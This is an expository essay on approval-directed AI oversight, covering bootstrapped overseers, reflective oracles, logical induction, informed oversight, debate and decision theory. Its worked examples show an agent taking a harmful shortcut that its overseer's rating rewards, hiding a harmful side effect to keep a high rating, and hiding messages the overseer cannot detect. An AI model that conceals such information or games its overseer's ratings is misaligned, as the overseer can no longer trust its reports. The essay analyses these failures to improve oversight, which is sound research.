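Hugh's rating of an action often depends on what Arthur will do next, and he can find out most easily by asking Arthur. Arbital's essay on bootstrapping makes such questions part of the design. Approval direction works best with a very capable overseer, and Christiano proposed producing one in stages. An overseer who thinks for a long time can judge an agent slightly more capable than he is. With that agent's help, he can judge one slightly more capable still. This continues until the available technology, rather than the overseer, limits how capable the agent can be.

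Hypothetical ratings make it easy to set up a case where the agent, Arthur, and the overseer, Hugh, model each other, because Hugh can consult Arthur before he answers. But Arthur then has to predict a judgement that depends on what Arthur tells Hugh.

### Which Arthur does Hugh consult?

Suppose there is a series of Arthurs. Hugh judges Arthur 1 without help, Arthur 2 with help from Arthur 1, and so on. To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur 4 has to predict what Arthur 3 would tell Hugh, which depends on Arthur 2, then on Arthur 1, and finally on Hugh's unaided judgement.

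Alternatively, Hugh can consult the same Arthur he is rating. Arthur's advice then depends on what Hugh would say after hearing it, and the chain never ends. Christiano's essay begins with the gradual-improvement version, but he also writes that "we have defined the entire infinite regress before Arthur takes his first action".

The difference can change what Arthur does. Suppose Arthur can do a job by a careful method or by a shortcut. Hugh asks Arthur which it would choose and gives the answer some weight:

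| Arthur's answer | Hugh's rating of the careful method | Hugh's rating of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None (Hugh judges alone) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Careful method | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Shortcut | 0.5 | 0.8 |

In the series, Arthur 1 predicts Hugh's unaided ratings and chooses the careful method. Hugh hears this and rates the careful method 0.7, so Arthur 2 and every later Arthur choose it too.

If Hugh consults the Arthur he is rating, the careful method is still a consistent choice, but so is the shortcut. An Arthur that expects to answer "shortcut" predicts a rating of 0.8 for the shortcut and 0.5 for the careful method. It therefore chooses the shortcut, and its expectation was correct. If *s* is the probability Arthur gives to answering "shortcut", the predicted ratings are:

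- careful method = 0.7 − 0.2s
- shortcut = 0.3 + 0.5s

The shortcut has the higher rating whenever *s* is above 4/7, or about 57%. Hypothetical ratings like these gave the same result in the choice between NULL and HACK, whatever Arthur expected to do. But once Hugh consults Arthur, Arthur's predictions about itself matter again, even though nobody has tampered with Hugh. If Hugh always favoured the method that Arthur didn't name, no definite answer from Arthur would be right, as with the two warehouse gates.

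The series avoids this ambiguity, but it can still repeat a mistake. If Arthur 1 wrongly chose the shortcut, Hugh would rate it 0.8, and every later Arthur would choose it too.

### The cost of a regress that ends

Working out every answer in full takes a lot of human time. Suppose Hugh asks ten questions before rating an action, each answer requires another Hugh to ask ten questions, and this goes on for four levels. Rating one action then takes 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 consultations. If each takes an hour, that is more than five years of full-time work for one person. A fifth level would bring the total to 111,110 consultations.

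Christiano therefore has the programmers train a model to imitate the result, using the ratings they collect by sometimes asking Hugh. Hugh then needs only ten quick answers from the model, and nobody has to work through the levels below. Arthur may be of little use at first, but as it improves, so do Hugh's ratings, and Arthur learns from those better ratings. Christiano and Amodei later worked at OpenAI on iterated amplification, a related method for training AI systems on tasks that people can't perform or judge directly. They had done only preliminary work on it when they described it.

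The imitation has to be accurate on the questions Hugh will ask, including ones unlike its training questions. Small errors can also build up. Suppose Hugh asks the model ten questions before each rating, and his rating is right only if all ten answers are. If the model answers each question correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, his ratings are right about 90% of the time. If a new model copies those ratings perfectly and Hugh asks it ten questions, his next ratings are right only about 37% of the time. Hugh can do better if he notices wrong answers, for example by asking the same thing in several ways, so the method also relies on his ability to check the model.

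Training doesn't remove the ambiguity about the shortcut either. As with HACK, an Arthur that starts above the threshold, here 57%, learns to keep choosing the shortcut.

### Can each have the other among its hypotheses?

Arthur might instead start with many hypotheses about how Hugh rates actions and use evidence to decide between them. This works well if one of the hypotheses is true, an assumption known as realizability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard guarantee that if a Bayesian reasoner starts by assigning the true hypothesis any positive probability, its predictions almost surely converge on the true probabilities. This holds even if the world changes, so the world may contain other agents that are still learning. The reasoner's total error over all time is at most proportional to log(1/*w*), where *w* is the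 starting probability of the true hypothesis. The bound for a hypothesis that starts at one in a million is therefore only twice the bound for one that starts at one in a thousand.

Without realizability, a reasoner can keep making the same mistake. Suppose Hugh approves of Arthur's work on alternate days, because he reacts to what happened the day before. Arthur considers only two hypotheses, that Hugh has a 90% chance of approving each day or that he has a 10% chance. After the first approval, Arthur is 90% confident in the first hypothesis. The next day's disapproval brings its confidence back to 50%, and it alternates between these two values forever. Arthur never learns the pattern because neither hypothesis includes it.

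Realizability fails for embedded agents like Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, who is smaller than her world. Arthur's world contains Arthur himself and an overseer who may be just as complex and may be using other copies of Arthur. A standard programming trick lets a program contain its own source code, but having the code doesn't give it time to run itself and everything around it before it has to act.

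More memory and speed wouldn't be enough for Arthur and Hugh to model each other. Suppose Arthur has a list of ways Hugh might rate actions, and Hugh has a list of ways Arthur might act. If Arthur's best policy isn't on Hugh's list, someone can add it, but that changes Hugh's expectations and therefore his ratings. His new way of rating may not be on Arthur's list, and adding it changes Arthur's best policy again. Meulemans and colleagues use this circularity to explain the "grain of truth" problem, which is to find a large class of hypotheses that already contains the agents who reason with it. AIXI doesn't solve this problem because it considers every computable environment but isn't computable itself, so its hypotheses don't include a world with a second AIXI.

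Two agents can model each other more easily if each considers only a small class of strategies. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave an example using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some round and then defect, or that defect forever once the other player defects. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is also one of them, so each player's hypotheses include what the other will do. But this class works only for one game with known payoffs.

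### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gives a way to model agents that reason about each other. It starts with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code. If each could predict the other perfectly, whichever was going to lose would switch, so the prediction would be wrong. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither finishes. Giving the players a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop, doesn't help, because the oracle can't in general predict programs that use a halting oracle themselves.

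A reflective oracle is a different imaginary device. A program can ask it whether the probability that some program returns 1 is greater than *p*, and the program in question may itself use the oracle. The oracle answers as follows:

- If the probability is greater than *p*, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than *p*, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random.

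The random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a "liar" program queries the oracle about whether its own chance of returning 1 is greater than one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. If it answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, where a random answer is allowed.

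Arthur could use such an oracle to predict Hugh's rating without running Hugh's program, even if that program uses the oracle to predict Arthur. Each question halves the range in which a probability could lie, so twenty questions are enough to find it to within about one in a million.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist. An oracle's answers determine how the programs that consult it behave, and that behaviour determines which answers are right. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one set of answers is right about the behaviour it produces.

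They also showed how agents can use the oracle to make choices. An agent choosing between two actions, with values u₁ and u₀ between 0 and 1, considers a coin whose chance of heads is (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. It asks the oracle whether this chance is greater than one half, which is true exactly when u₁ is greater than u₀. The agents follow causal decision theory, and when several of them interact, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

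There may be more than one equilibrium, and for each one there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. This ambiguity also affects the choice between the careful method and the shortcut. If u₁ is Hugh's rating of the shortcut, the coin's chance of heads is 0.65 if Arthur answers "shortcut" and 0.30 if it answers "careful method". The oracle can consistently say yes in the first case and no in the second. It can also say yes with probability 4/7, which makes the ratings equal. The theorem guarantees that Arthur and Hugh can have consistent beliefs about each other, but not that those beliefs lead to the method Hugh would have preferred by himself.

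No ordinary program can replace the oracle. If one could calculate the probability of each answer, a new liar program could run it, find its own probability of returning 1, and reliably return the less likely output. The original liar can't do this because it gets only a random yes or no.

An oracle is easier to compute if it only has to answer a limited set of questions. Suppose Arthur and Hugh are programs that always finish, and that call the oracle a limited number of times with questions from a fixed list. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn the list into an ordinary game, so that any method for finding a Nash equilibrium also finds the oracle's answers. With *n* questions on the list and at most *B* calls by each program, the game has n × (2B + 1) players. Two questions and ten calls would need 42 players, each with two options. So two simple programs could model each other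 without an impossible device, but a person who thinks up new questions as he goes doesn't meet the fixed-list condition.

### Oracles that a program can approach

A 2016 paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that at least one general reflective oracle is "limit-computable", meaning that a program can produce guesses that get arbitrarily close to the right answer, but nobody can tell from the guesses how close the latest one is. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defends a version of AIXI built on such an oracle as an excellent approach to embeddedness, because a program can keep improving its approximation of this AIXI for as long as it runs. The paper acknowledges as a serious limitation that this AIXI still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement.

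The 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor (2025) solve it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about that class. In a repeated game with known payoffs, Bayesian players with these beliefs eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium.

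Players who use Thompson sampling don't need to know the game, or even that other players exist. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, according to how probable it is, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Wyeth and colleagues proved that the probability that each player's strategy is close to a best reply approaches 1. With this method, Arthur would sometimes act on an unlikely theory of what Hugh wants, and the proof doesn't limit the harm this might do.

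A 2001 result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young seemed to rule out such learning. They proved that if each player's payoffs are shifted by a small random amount, the players in games like Matching Pennies almost surely never learn to predict each other. A rational player randomises only if both options look exactly equally good, and after a random shift they almost never do. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class doesn't allow shifts by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence the players' estimates enough to make two options exactly equal. The agreement between the players therefore depends heavily on the oracle.

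All the players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. Copies of Arthur advising one another might qualify, but a human Hugh has no such oracle. If Hugh's behaviour is computable, it is still among Arthur's hypotheses, so Arthur could learn to predict him, but the theorem does not show that Hugh would learn to predict Arthur.

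### Agents that predict themselves

Hugh needs to know what Arthur will do after the present step, just as an agent that plans ahead needs to know what it will do itself. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own later actions instead of planning them. It looks only one step ahead and picks the action that leads to the most reward if it then behaves as it expects to. Catt and colleagues assumed that Self-AIXI's own policy was among the policies it considered, but didn't construct a class of policies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one with reflective oracles. A single oracle makes sense here because there is only one agent.

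An agent with accurate beliefs about itself can still make bad choices. Meulemans and colleagues proved that, for any fixed number of planning steps, there is an environment and a prior for which Self-AIXI never settles on the best policy by its own beliefs, even though the true environment is among its hypotheses. There had been reason to hope that Self-AIXI would improve with experience, because once it has learned to predict its own one-step planning, looking one step further amounts to planning two steps, then three, and so on. Agents that plan further and more accurately over time avoid the problem.

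Meulemans and colleagues also extend self-prediction to groups. Each agent has hypotheses about whole "universes", including its own behaviour and everyone else's. To make this consistent, Meulemans and colleagues introduce the "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that averages over all the programs in a large class, including programs that consult the predictor. They prove that one exists for every suitable prior, but don't know whether it is unique. Its predictions converge on the truth in every universe in the class. Programs may consult it only a limited number of times for each piece of output, and all agents that use it must start from the same prior. Reflective oracles allow different priors, which seems closer to the situation of Arthur and Hugh.

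The agents in these groups end up with beliefs that fit what they observe and strategies that are nearly optimal given those beliefs. They may still be wrong about actions that nobody takes, as in the five-and-ten problem.

These agents also treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents, as evidential decision theory recommends, so they cooperate with an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues see this as a route to cooperation. They proved that a Solomonoff prior, which gives simpler universes more probability, always links an agent to its surroundings. Two similar agents take less code to describe together than separately, so universes that contain them get more probability.

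The same reasoning can work against Hugh when the similar agent is his adviser. Suppose Arthur expects the copy advising Hugh to make the same choice it does. Hugh would rate the shortcut 0.8 if the copy advised it, and the careful method 0.7 if the copy advised that instead. Arthur compares these two ratings and takes the shortcut, whatever it expected to do beforehand, even though Hugh would have preferred the careful method if he had judged alone.

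## How can the agent estimate a judgement nobody has computed?

V(a) is how good Hugh, the overseer, would consider action a after reflection. Usually nobody carries out that reflection, so Arthur, the agent, has to estimate what Hugh would conclude.

If someone specifies exactly which Hugh is meant, what procedure he follows and what he sees, his verdict has a definite value, just as the millionth digit of π does before anyone calculates it. If the procedure involves randomness, the average verdict over all the random outcomes is still a definite number. Arthur lacks only the computing time to find either value.

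*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this logical uncertainty with uncertainty about the world. If a program's output depends on a coin toss you didn't see, you have to look at the coin, but if it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, you can work it out just by thinking. Arthur usually faces both kinds of uncertainty. It may not know what Hugh remembers about last month's meeting, and even if it did, it couldn't work through all of his reasoning.

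### Why ordinary probability theory gives no answer

In probability theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose Hugh's procedure, written as a program, would return a rating of 0.8 for some action. That is a mathematical truth, so in formal logic "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A reasoner who obeyed the rule would have to be at least as sure of Hugh's rating as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues make this point about a digit of π, and note that I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950.

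The theory therefore requires Arthur to be certain of the right answer, which doesn't help until Arthur knows what that answer is. Some researchers have proposed suspending the rule until someone proves the implication, but this doesn't specify what probability Arthur should use in the meantime.

The usual argument for obeying the rules of probability also fails. It says that anyone who violates them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Suppose Arthur would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the 87,653rd digit is even. A bookmaker who has calculated that the digit is odd can keep selling him losing tickets. By this standard, any reasoner who doesn't already know all of mathematics is irrational.

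### Two boxes and a diamond

Arthur sometimes doesn't need to know how Hugh's reflection would end. According to Arbital, in the example with a diamond in one of two boxes, predicting Hugh's verdict is as good as predicting where the diamond is if Hugh thinks for at least as long as Arthur and uses at least as much evidence.

The mathematical basis for this is the law of iterated expectations, which says that your present estimate equals the average of the estimates you expect to have after learning more:

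E[P(diamond in A | what Hugh knows) | what Arthur knows] = P(diamond in A | what Arthur knows)

Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 70% chance that the diamond is in box A. Hugh knows everything Arthur knows and will also scan the boxes. The scanner points to A 90% of the time if the diamond is in A, and 20% of the time if it is in B.

- The scanner points to A with probability 0.69. Hugh's probability for A then rises to 0.63/0.69, or about 0.913.
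- It points to B with probability 0.31. Hugh's probability for A then falls to 0.07/0.31, or about 0.226.

The average is 0.69 × 0.913 + 0.31 × 0.226, which is 0.70 again. If Hugh rates each box by how likely it is to hold the diamond, Arthur expects a rating of 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B, so it opens A, as it would if it wanted the diamond for itself.

This works only if Hugh's ratings are probabilities. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 55% chance that the diamond is in box A. It expects that Hugh has a 40% chance of becoming certain of A and a 60% chance of giving A a probability of 25%. Hugh's average rating for A is then 0.55, the same as Arthur's estimate. But if Hugh gives 1 to the box he thinks is likelier and 0 to the other, Arthur expects ratings of 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B, so it opens B even though A is more likely to hold the diamond.

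The law also requires that Hugh has all of Arthur's evidence and that both would draw the same conclusions from it. Suppose Arthur has found an argument that makes it 90% likely that the diamond is in A. It expects Hugh to miss the argument, however long he thinks, and to settle on 40%. The expected ratings are then 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. Arthur therefore opens B, even though it believes there is only a 10% chance that the diamond is there.

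### Thoughts the overseer didn't have

A more intelligent overseer can still miss Arthur's argument. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that an agent choosing an action may think of things that the overseer doesn't think of when judging it. The overseer's rating has to be an "efficient estimate" relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent can't predict whether the rating will be too high or too low. In the diamond example, Arthur can predict that Hugh's rating of A will be too low.

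The obvious remedy is for Arthur to tell Hugh the argument. This works in Arbital's example of a Sudoku puzzle, where the overseer wants a partly completed grid that can be extended to a full solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle himself, but his solution may not match the squares Arthur has filled in. Arthur can show him the rest of its solution, so that he can check that the grid can be completed.

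Hugh has more trouble judging Arthur's work when Arthur can't show that it meets the requirement. A one-way function, such as SHA-256, is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If Hugh wants a string that the function produces from an input beginning with 111, Arthur can prove it has found one by revealing the input. If Hugh instead wants a string that the function doesn't produce from any short input beginning with 111, Arthur can almost certainly succeed by picking a string at random, but it can't easily prove this, because a string secretly made from a forbidden input would look the same. Similarly, if Hugh can't tell whether a picture of a cat contains a hidden message, he has to give clean and doctored pictures the same score, so his ratings give Arthur no reason to prefer the clean ones.

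A comment on the Arbital page points out that in these last two cases there is no short proof that Arthur's output is good, though there may be a short proof that it is bad. Hugh therefore needs a way to get Arthur to reveal arguments against its own proposals.

Rewarding the agent for explanations doesn't reliably achieve this. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders discusses Christiano's suggestion that the agent maximise the overseer's rating plus a bonus for how informative its explanation is. This fails when a good explanation would lower the rating by more than the bonus. Say Hugh would rate a shortcut 0.9, but only 0.2 if he knew about a harmful side effect. If the bonus for disclosing the side effect is 0.3, Arthur gets 0.5 if it discloses and 0.9 if it doesn't, so it keeps quiet.

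A bonus of 0.8 would make Arthur admit the harmful shortcut, for a total of 1.0. But suppose there is also a safe action that Hugh would rate 0.9, with a bonus of only 0.05 because it needs so little explanation. Its total is 0.95, so Arthur takes the shortcut and confesses. The comment on the Arbital page makes the general objection that an agent rewarded for information will choose actions that give it a lot to explain.

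Hugh could instead look at Arthur's reasoning directly. Arbital says this would give him the information he needs, but he would have to understand something about how Arthur's mind works. That may be difficult if Arthur's opinion comes from patterns it learned from millions of examples and can't put into words.

### A market in mathematical claims

Even if Hugh considers everything Arthur has thought of, Arthur still has to guess where Hugh's longer reflection would lead. Garrabrant and colleagues offer a theory of how to make such guesses well. They imagine a stock market in which each share is worth a dollar if a particular mathematical claim is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a claim is the price of its share, so a probability of 0.5 means that anyone may buy or sell the share for 50 cents.

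A slow "deductive process" publishes proofs over time. Each day, traders look at the prices and place orders, using programs that run in time polynomial in the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, counting only outcomes that the published proofs haven't yet ruled out. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit its prices.

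For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy a share every day. Each share pays a dollar once the proof comes out, so the trader's profit grows without limit.

A trader can profit without knowing which claims are true. Suppose the deductive process proves that at least one of two claims holds, while their shares cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost 5 dollars and must be worth at least 10. In Arthur's case, the two claims might be "Hugh's final rating is at least 0.5" and "Hugh's final rating is below 0.5". A trader could profit from those prices without knowing anything about Hugh, so a logical inductor has to learn to make its estimates consistent with each other.

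Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves this. It combines the traders into one large trader, includes more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the combined trader wouldn't trade. Such prices exist only because every trader's orders have to change smoothly as prices change. For example, if traders could all buy the claim "this claim's price today is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents, and all sell it otherwise, no price would be stable. With smooth orders, buying and selling balance at some price. This matters to Arthur because Hugh's verdict may depend on Arthur's own estimates. Reflective oracles avoid the same kind of contradiction by randomising, but unlike them, a logical inductor can be computed by an ordinary program.

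A logical inductor's probabilities converge to values that obey the ordinary rules of probability. The inductor also learns patterns long before it can check them. Suppose a program always returns 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and confirming it for the *n*th input takes far more than *n* days. The inductor still learns to be nearly certain, by day *n*, that the *n*th output is 0, 1 or 2.

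Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan. Once Hardy had confirmed enough of Ramanujan's unproved formulas, he had reason to believe new ones he couldn't yet check. Similarly, if Arthur had seen Hugh's long reflections end in approval for thousands of routine repairs, it could expect approval for the next one. Where the inductor finds no usable pattern, it uses frequencies instead. For example, if it can't predict distant digits of π, it learns to give each a 10% chance of being a 7.

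Logical inductors also learn to trust their later beliefs more than their present ones. If Hugh were Arthur with more time to think, this would nearly restore the argument about the diamond in the case of logical uncertainty. But Hugh is a different reasoner, and Arthur may have good reason to expect him to be wrong.

### Why a single important judgement isn't covered

Suppose Arthur is a logical inductor and has to estimate whether Hugh, after long thought, would approve of releasing a new kind of microbe. Arthur has never faced a similar question, and the release can't be undone. None of these guarantees implies that its estimate will be any good.

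One reason is that they apply only in the long run. When Garrabrant and colleagues say that an inductor learns a pattern "in a timely manner", they mean that for any margin of error there is some day after which its estimates stay within that margin. They put no limit on how late that day may be, and they call the bounds on how fast their algorithm converges "uncomputable". Arthur could therefore satisfy the definition and still be wrong about everything it ever has to decide.

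Another reason is that a trader exploits the market only if its profits are unlimited. If Arthur prices approval of the release at 95 cents and Hugh would disapprove, a trader who sells one share makes 95 cents, and one who sells a thousand makes 950 dollars. Either way the profit is finite, so Arthur still counts as a logical inductor. The definition rules out making the same kind of mistake forever, but a mistake about the microbe might matter only once.

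Getting feedback is also difficult. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's errors on a series of questions average out to zero if a fast enough program can work out the answer to each question before the next estimate is due. To meet this condition, somebody would have to keep carrying out Hugh's long reflections, and hypothetical ratings were meant to avoid most of that work.

Without such feedback, an inductor's estimates can all be wrong in the same direction for a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of claims in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where every claim in a group depends on whether the same distant digit of π is even. A reasoner who can't work out the digit should give each claim a 50% chance. But if the digit for a group of a billion claims is even, all of them are true. Hugh's verdicts on a million of Arthur's decisions might likewise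 depend on whether Hugh would conclude, after long thought, that insects can suffer. Giving each decision a 50% chance of approval might be reasonable, but the million errors wouldn't cancel out.

Arthur also can't tell the algorithm to concentrate on the microbe. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, and their algorithm has no obvious way to direct its effort there. They suggest that another program might choose which questions to work on and consult a partly trained inductor, but they call this idea speculative. They don't intend logical inductors for practical use, and compare them with idealised theories of prediction that can't be used directly but have inspired useful methods.

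This weakens Christiano's claim that approval direction doesn't commit its designer to a prior over logical facts. He expected Arthur to defer to V about which prior future systems should use, but Arthur has to estimate V with the prior it already has. If that prior makes Arthur too confident about Hugh's long reflections, it may also make Arthur too confident that Hugh would approve of keeping that prior. Arthur can escape this problem if the real Hugh sometimes gives his opinion, which doesn't depend on Arthur's prior.

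### Analysing the judgement, or shortening it

The agent could analyse the procedure that would produce the next verdict instead of learning from past ones. The Alignment Research Center is attempting this with its plan to estimate a neural network's failures from its weights.

Suppose an automated overseer approves a proposal only if it passes all 20 of the overseer's checks. Arthur can't run the checks in time, but it can see from their code that the proposal has about a 99% chance of passing each one. If Arthur treats the checks as independent, the chance of approval is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Then Arthur notices that ten of the checks read the same sensor, so they pass or fail together. Those ten count as one check, which leaves eleven independent checks and raises the estimate to 0.99¹¹, or about 90%.

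This kind of estimate needs no record of earlier verdicts, so it could apply to a question nobody has asked before. But it is only as good as the connections Arthur has noticed, and the 90% figure doesn't show whether Arthur has missed any. It also requires a written procedure that Arthur can read, such as an automated overseer's code, so it doesn't work for Hugh's judgements.

Debate can shorten Hugh's judgement. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge, and each gets rewarded for winning. In the earlier example of recursive consultation, rating one action took 11,110 consultations over four levels. In a debate, one system gives its answer along with the ten smaller answers it depends on. The other picks the one it considers false. The first then defends that answer with ten still smaller ones, and so on. After four rounds, Hugh has to judge only one small claim.

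If every false answer depends on at least one false smaller answer, an opponent that can always find the false smaller answer will lead Hugh to a claim he can see is wrong. A system that expects such an opponent does best by telling the truth. Arthur could then predict the result of a four-round debate instead of the result of the full reflection. It would also be practical for Hugh to hold some of the debates, which would supply part of the feedback that logical induction requires.

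Debate also gives an opponent a reason to look for arguments against a proposal, which the hidden-message and one-way-function cases require. But the opponent has to be able to find those arguments. If Arthur made its string from a forbidden input, the opponent has no practical way to discover that input from the string alone and would need to see Arthur's working.

Some judgements also don't depend on any one step. Hugh's opinion of the microbe might rest on a hundred small considerations, each of which Arthur has exaggerated slightly. An opponent could show that any one of them was exaggerated, but that wouldn't change Hugh's opinion.

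### How accurate does the estimate have to be?

A designer would probably train a model on examples of Hugh's judgements and use its output as Arthur's estimate. The model could learn only from reflection that someone has done. Arbital suggests that this reflection might involve people working with existing AI systems for perhaps a week at a time, and calls it a "big open question" whether they would then be well enough informed. Even a model that perfectly imitated a week of Hugh's thought could miss what he would have realised in the second week.

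A designer might test the model by checking how often it agrees with Hugh about which of two actions is better. High agreement can be misleading, because Arthur searches all the available actions for the one with the highest estimate. Suppose Hugh would rate one action 0.7 and a thousand others 0.5, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model ranks the good action above any given mediocre one 92% of the time, but when Arthur chooses from all 1,001, it picks the good action only about 12% of the time. The highest estimate among the thousand mediocre actions is typically about 0.82, because some of the errors are large and positive. With a million mediocre actions it would be about 0.99, so a more thorough search makes the problem worse.

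How much an error matters also depends on the ratings. Take the graded ratings from the bridge example, and let Hugh also give 1 to waiting when the bridge would have collapsed. If *p* is the probability of a collapse, then:

- expected rating of crossing = 1 − p
- expected rating of waiting = 0.995(1 − p) + p = 0.995 + 0.005p

Arthur crosses if *p* is below about 0.5%. Suppose Hugh would check whether the bridge is sound with a long engineering calculation that Arthur has no time to do. Arthur has all the measurements, so its uncertainty is entirely logical. If the right estimate is 1% and Arthur arrives at 0.4%, it drives across. Graded ratings make Arthur cautious about risks it recognises, but they can't correct an estimate that is too low.

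Hugh can make Arthur ask him by rating asking highly. If he would rate it at 0.998, Arthur crosses without asking only when *p* is below 0.2%. But an Arthur that wrongly puts the risk at 0.1% still crosses. Arbital therefore recommends that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even if Arthur knows what Hugh wants. For example, Hugh could rate any crossing without permission at no more than 0.9, whether or not the bridge holds. Arthur would then ask first however confident it was that the bridge would hold, provided it recognised the decision as one of this kind.

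Checking whether Arthur's estimates are good enough takes a lot of Hugh's time. Suppose Hugh wants to be 95% confident that Arthur makes a serious mistake about his verdict in fewer than one case in 200. If the errors are independent, he has to examine about 600 randomly chosen cases and find no serious mistakes. At three hours each, that is 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. If many of the verdicts depend on the same unsettled question, as in the example of insects, he learns much less from the 600 cases.

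## Whose decision theory does the agent follow?

Even if the agent, Arthur, could perfectly predict the ratings given by the overseer, Hugh, the system would still involve two decision theories. Hugh needs one to judge how good an action is, and Arthur needs one to judge which action will get the best rating. Oesterheld asked which theory describes the whole system's behaviour when the two disagree, and found that it depends on what Hugh looks at before he gives his rating.

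### Two formulas for Hugh and two for Arthur

Oesterheld's model is a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Arthur takes an action *a*. Part of the world's history, H, influences Arthur, and Arthur influences another part. Hugh sees the action, makes an observation *o* of the world, and gives a reward R. He may also have private information *e* about how to calculate the reward, such as values that nobody could express in a form Arthur's program can use.

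Hugh could reward actions for any reason, for example by always rewarding honesty whatever it led to. Oesterheld assumes instead that he estimates U(H), how good the world's history is by the designer's standards. He can do this in two ways:

- evidential: R = E[U(H) | a, o, e]
- causal: R = E[U(H) | do(a), o, e]

The notation do(a), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that something outside the model sets the action to *a*, so the action is no longer evidence about its usual causes. Arthur has the same two options when it estimates its reward. It maximises E[R | a] if it follows EDT and E[R | do(a)] if it follows CDT.

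If Hugh believes in CDT, he agrees that the evidential formula gives the best estimate of how well things went once Arthur has acted, but he thinks no one should choose by it. Arthur, however, will choose by whatever formula Hugh uses to rate his actions. If Arthur takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, Hugh may be 90% sure that it contains the million, yet he has to rate the choice as if he had learned nothing from it. Otherwise he will teach Arthur to one-box.

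### Newcomb's problem under both kinds of rating

Suppose the predictor is again right 90% of the time, and Hugh's rating is the number of dollars he thinks Arthur has gained.

In Oesterheld's first case, Hugh counts the money before he gives the rating. Both of his formulas give the same answer, because once he knows the amount, he learns nothing more about it from the choice. Arthur is in effect trying to get as much money as possible using its own decision theory, so it takes one box if it follows EDT and both if it follows CDT.

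If Hugh favours one-boxing, he can't correct Arthur, a CDT agent, by honestly reporting a poor result. Arthur usually gets a rating of 1,000 for taking both boxes, as it expected. It believes that the opaque box was already empty and that taking only that box would have earned 0.

In the second case, someone secretly invests the money in things Hugh cares about and never tells him how much there was. Hugh sees only which boxes Arthur took. If he uses the evidential formula, he rates taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. An Arthur that follows CDT now takes one box because its choice affects Hugh's rating, even though it still doesn't believe that its choice affects what is in the box.

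If Hugh uses the causal formula and thinks there is a 50% chance that the opaque box contains the million, he scores taking one box at 500,000 and taking both at 501,000. An Arthur that follows EDT then takes both. Oesterheld's table lists all eight combinations, and its last column gives the choice in Newcomb's problem for each.

| Hugh rates by | Arthur's theory | Hugh's theory | Resulting theory | Boxes taken |
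|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | CDT | EDT | CDT | Both |
| Outcome | CDT | CDT | CDT | Both |
| Outcome | EDT | EDT | EDT | One |
| Outcome | EDT | CDT | EDT | One |
| Action alone | CDT | EDT | EDT | One |
| Action alone | CDT | CDT | CDT | Both |
| Action alone | EDT | EDT | EDT | One |
| Action alone | EDT | CDT | CDT | Both |

### Why the result holds

The proof relies on the law of iterated expectations from the diamond example. The rows where Arthur and Hugh agree follow almost directly from it, and the other rows need one more step.

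Take an Arthur that follows EDT and a Hugh who uses the causal formula. If Hugh sees the outcome, Arthur's expected reward is:

E[R | a] = Σ P(e, o | a) × E[U(H) | do(a), o, e]

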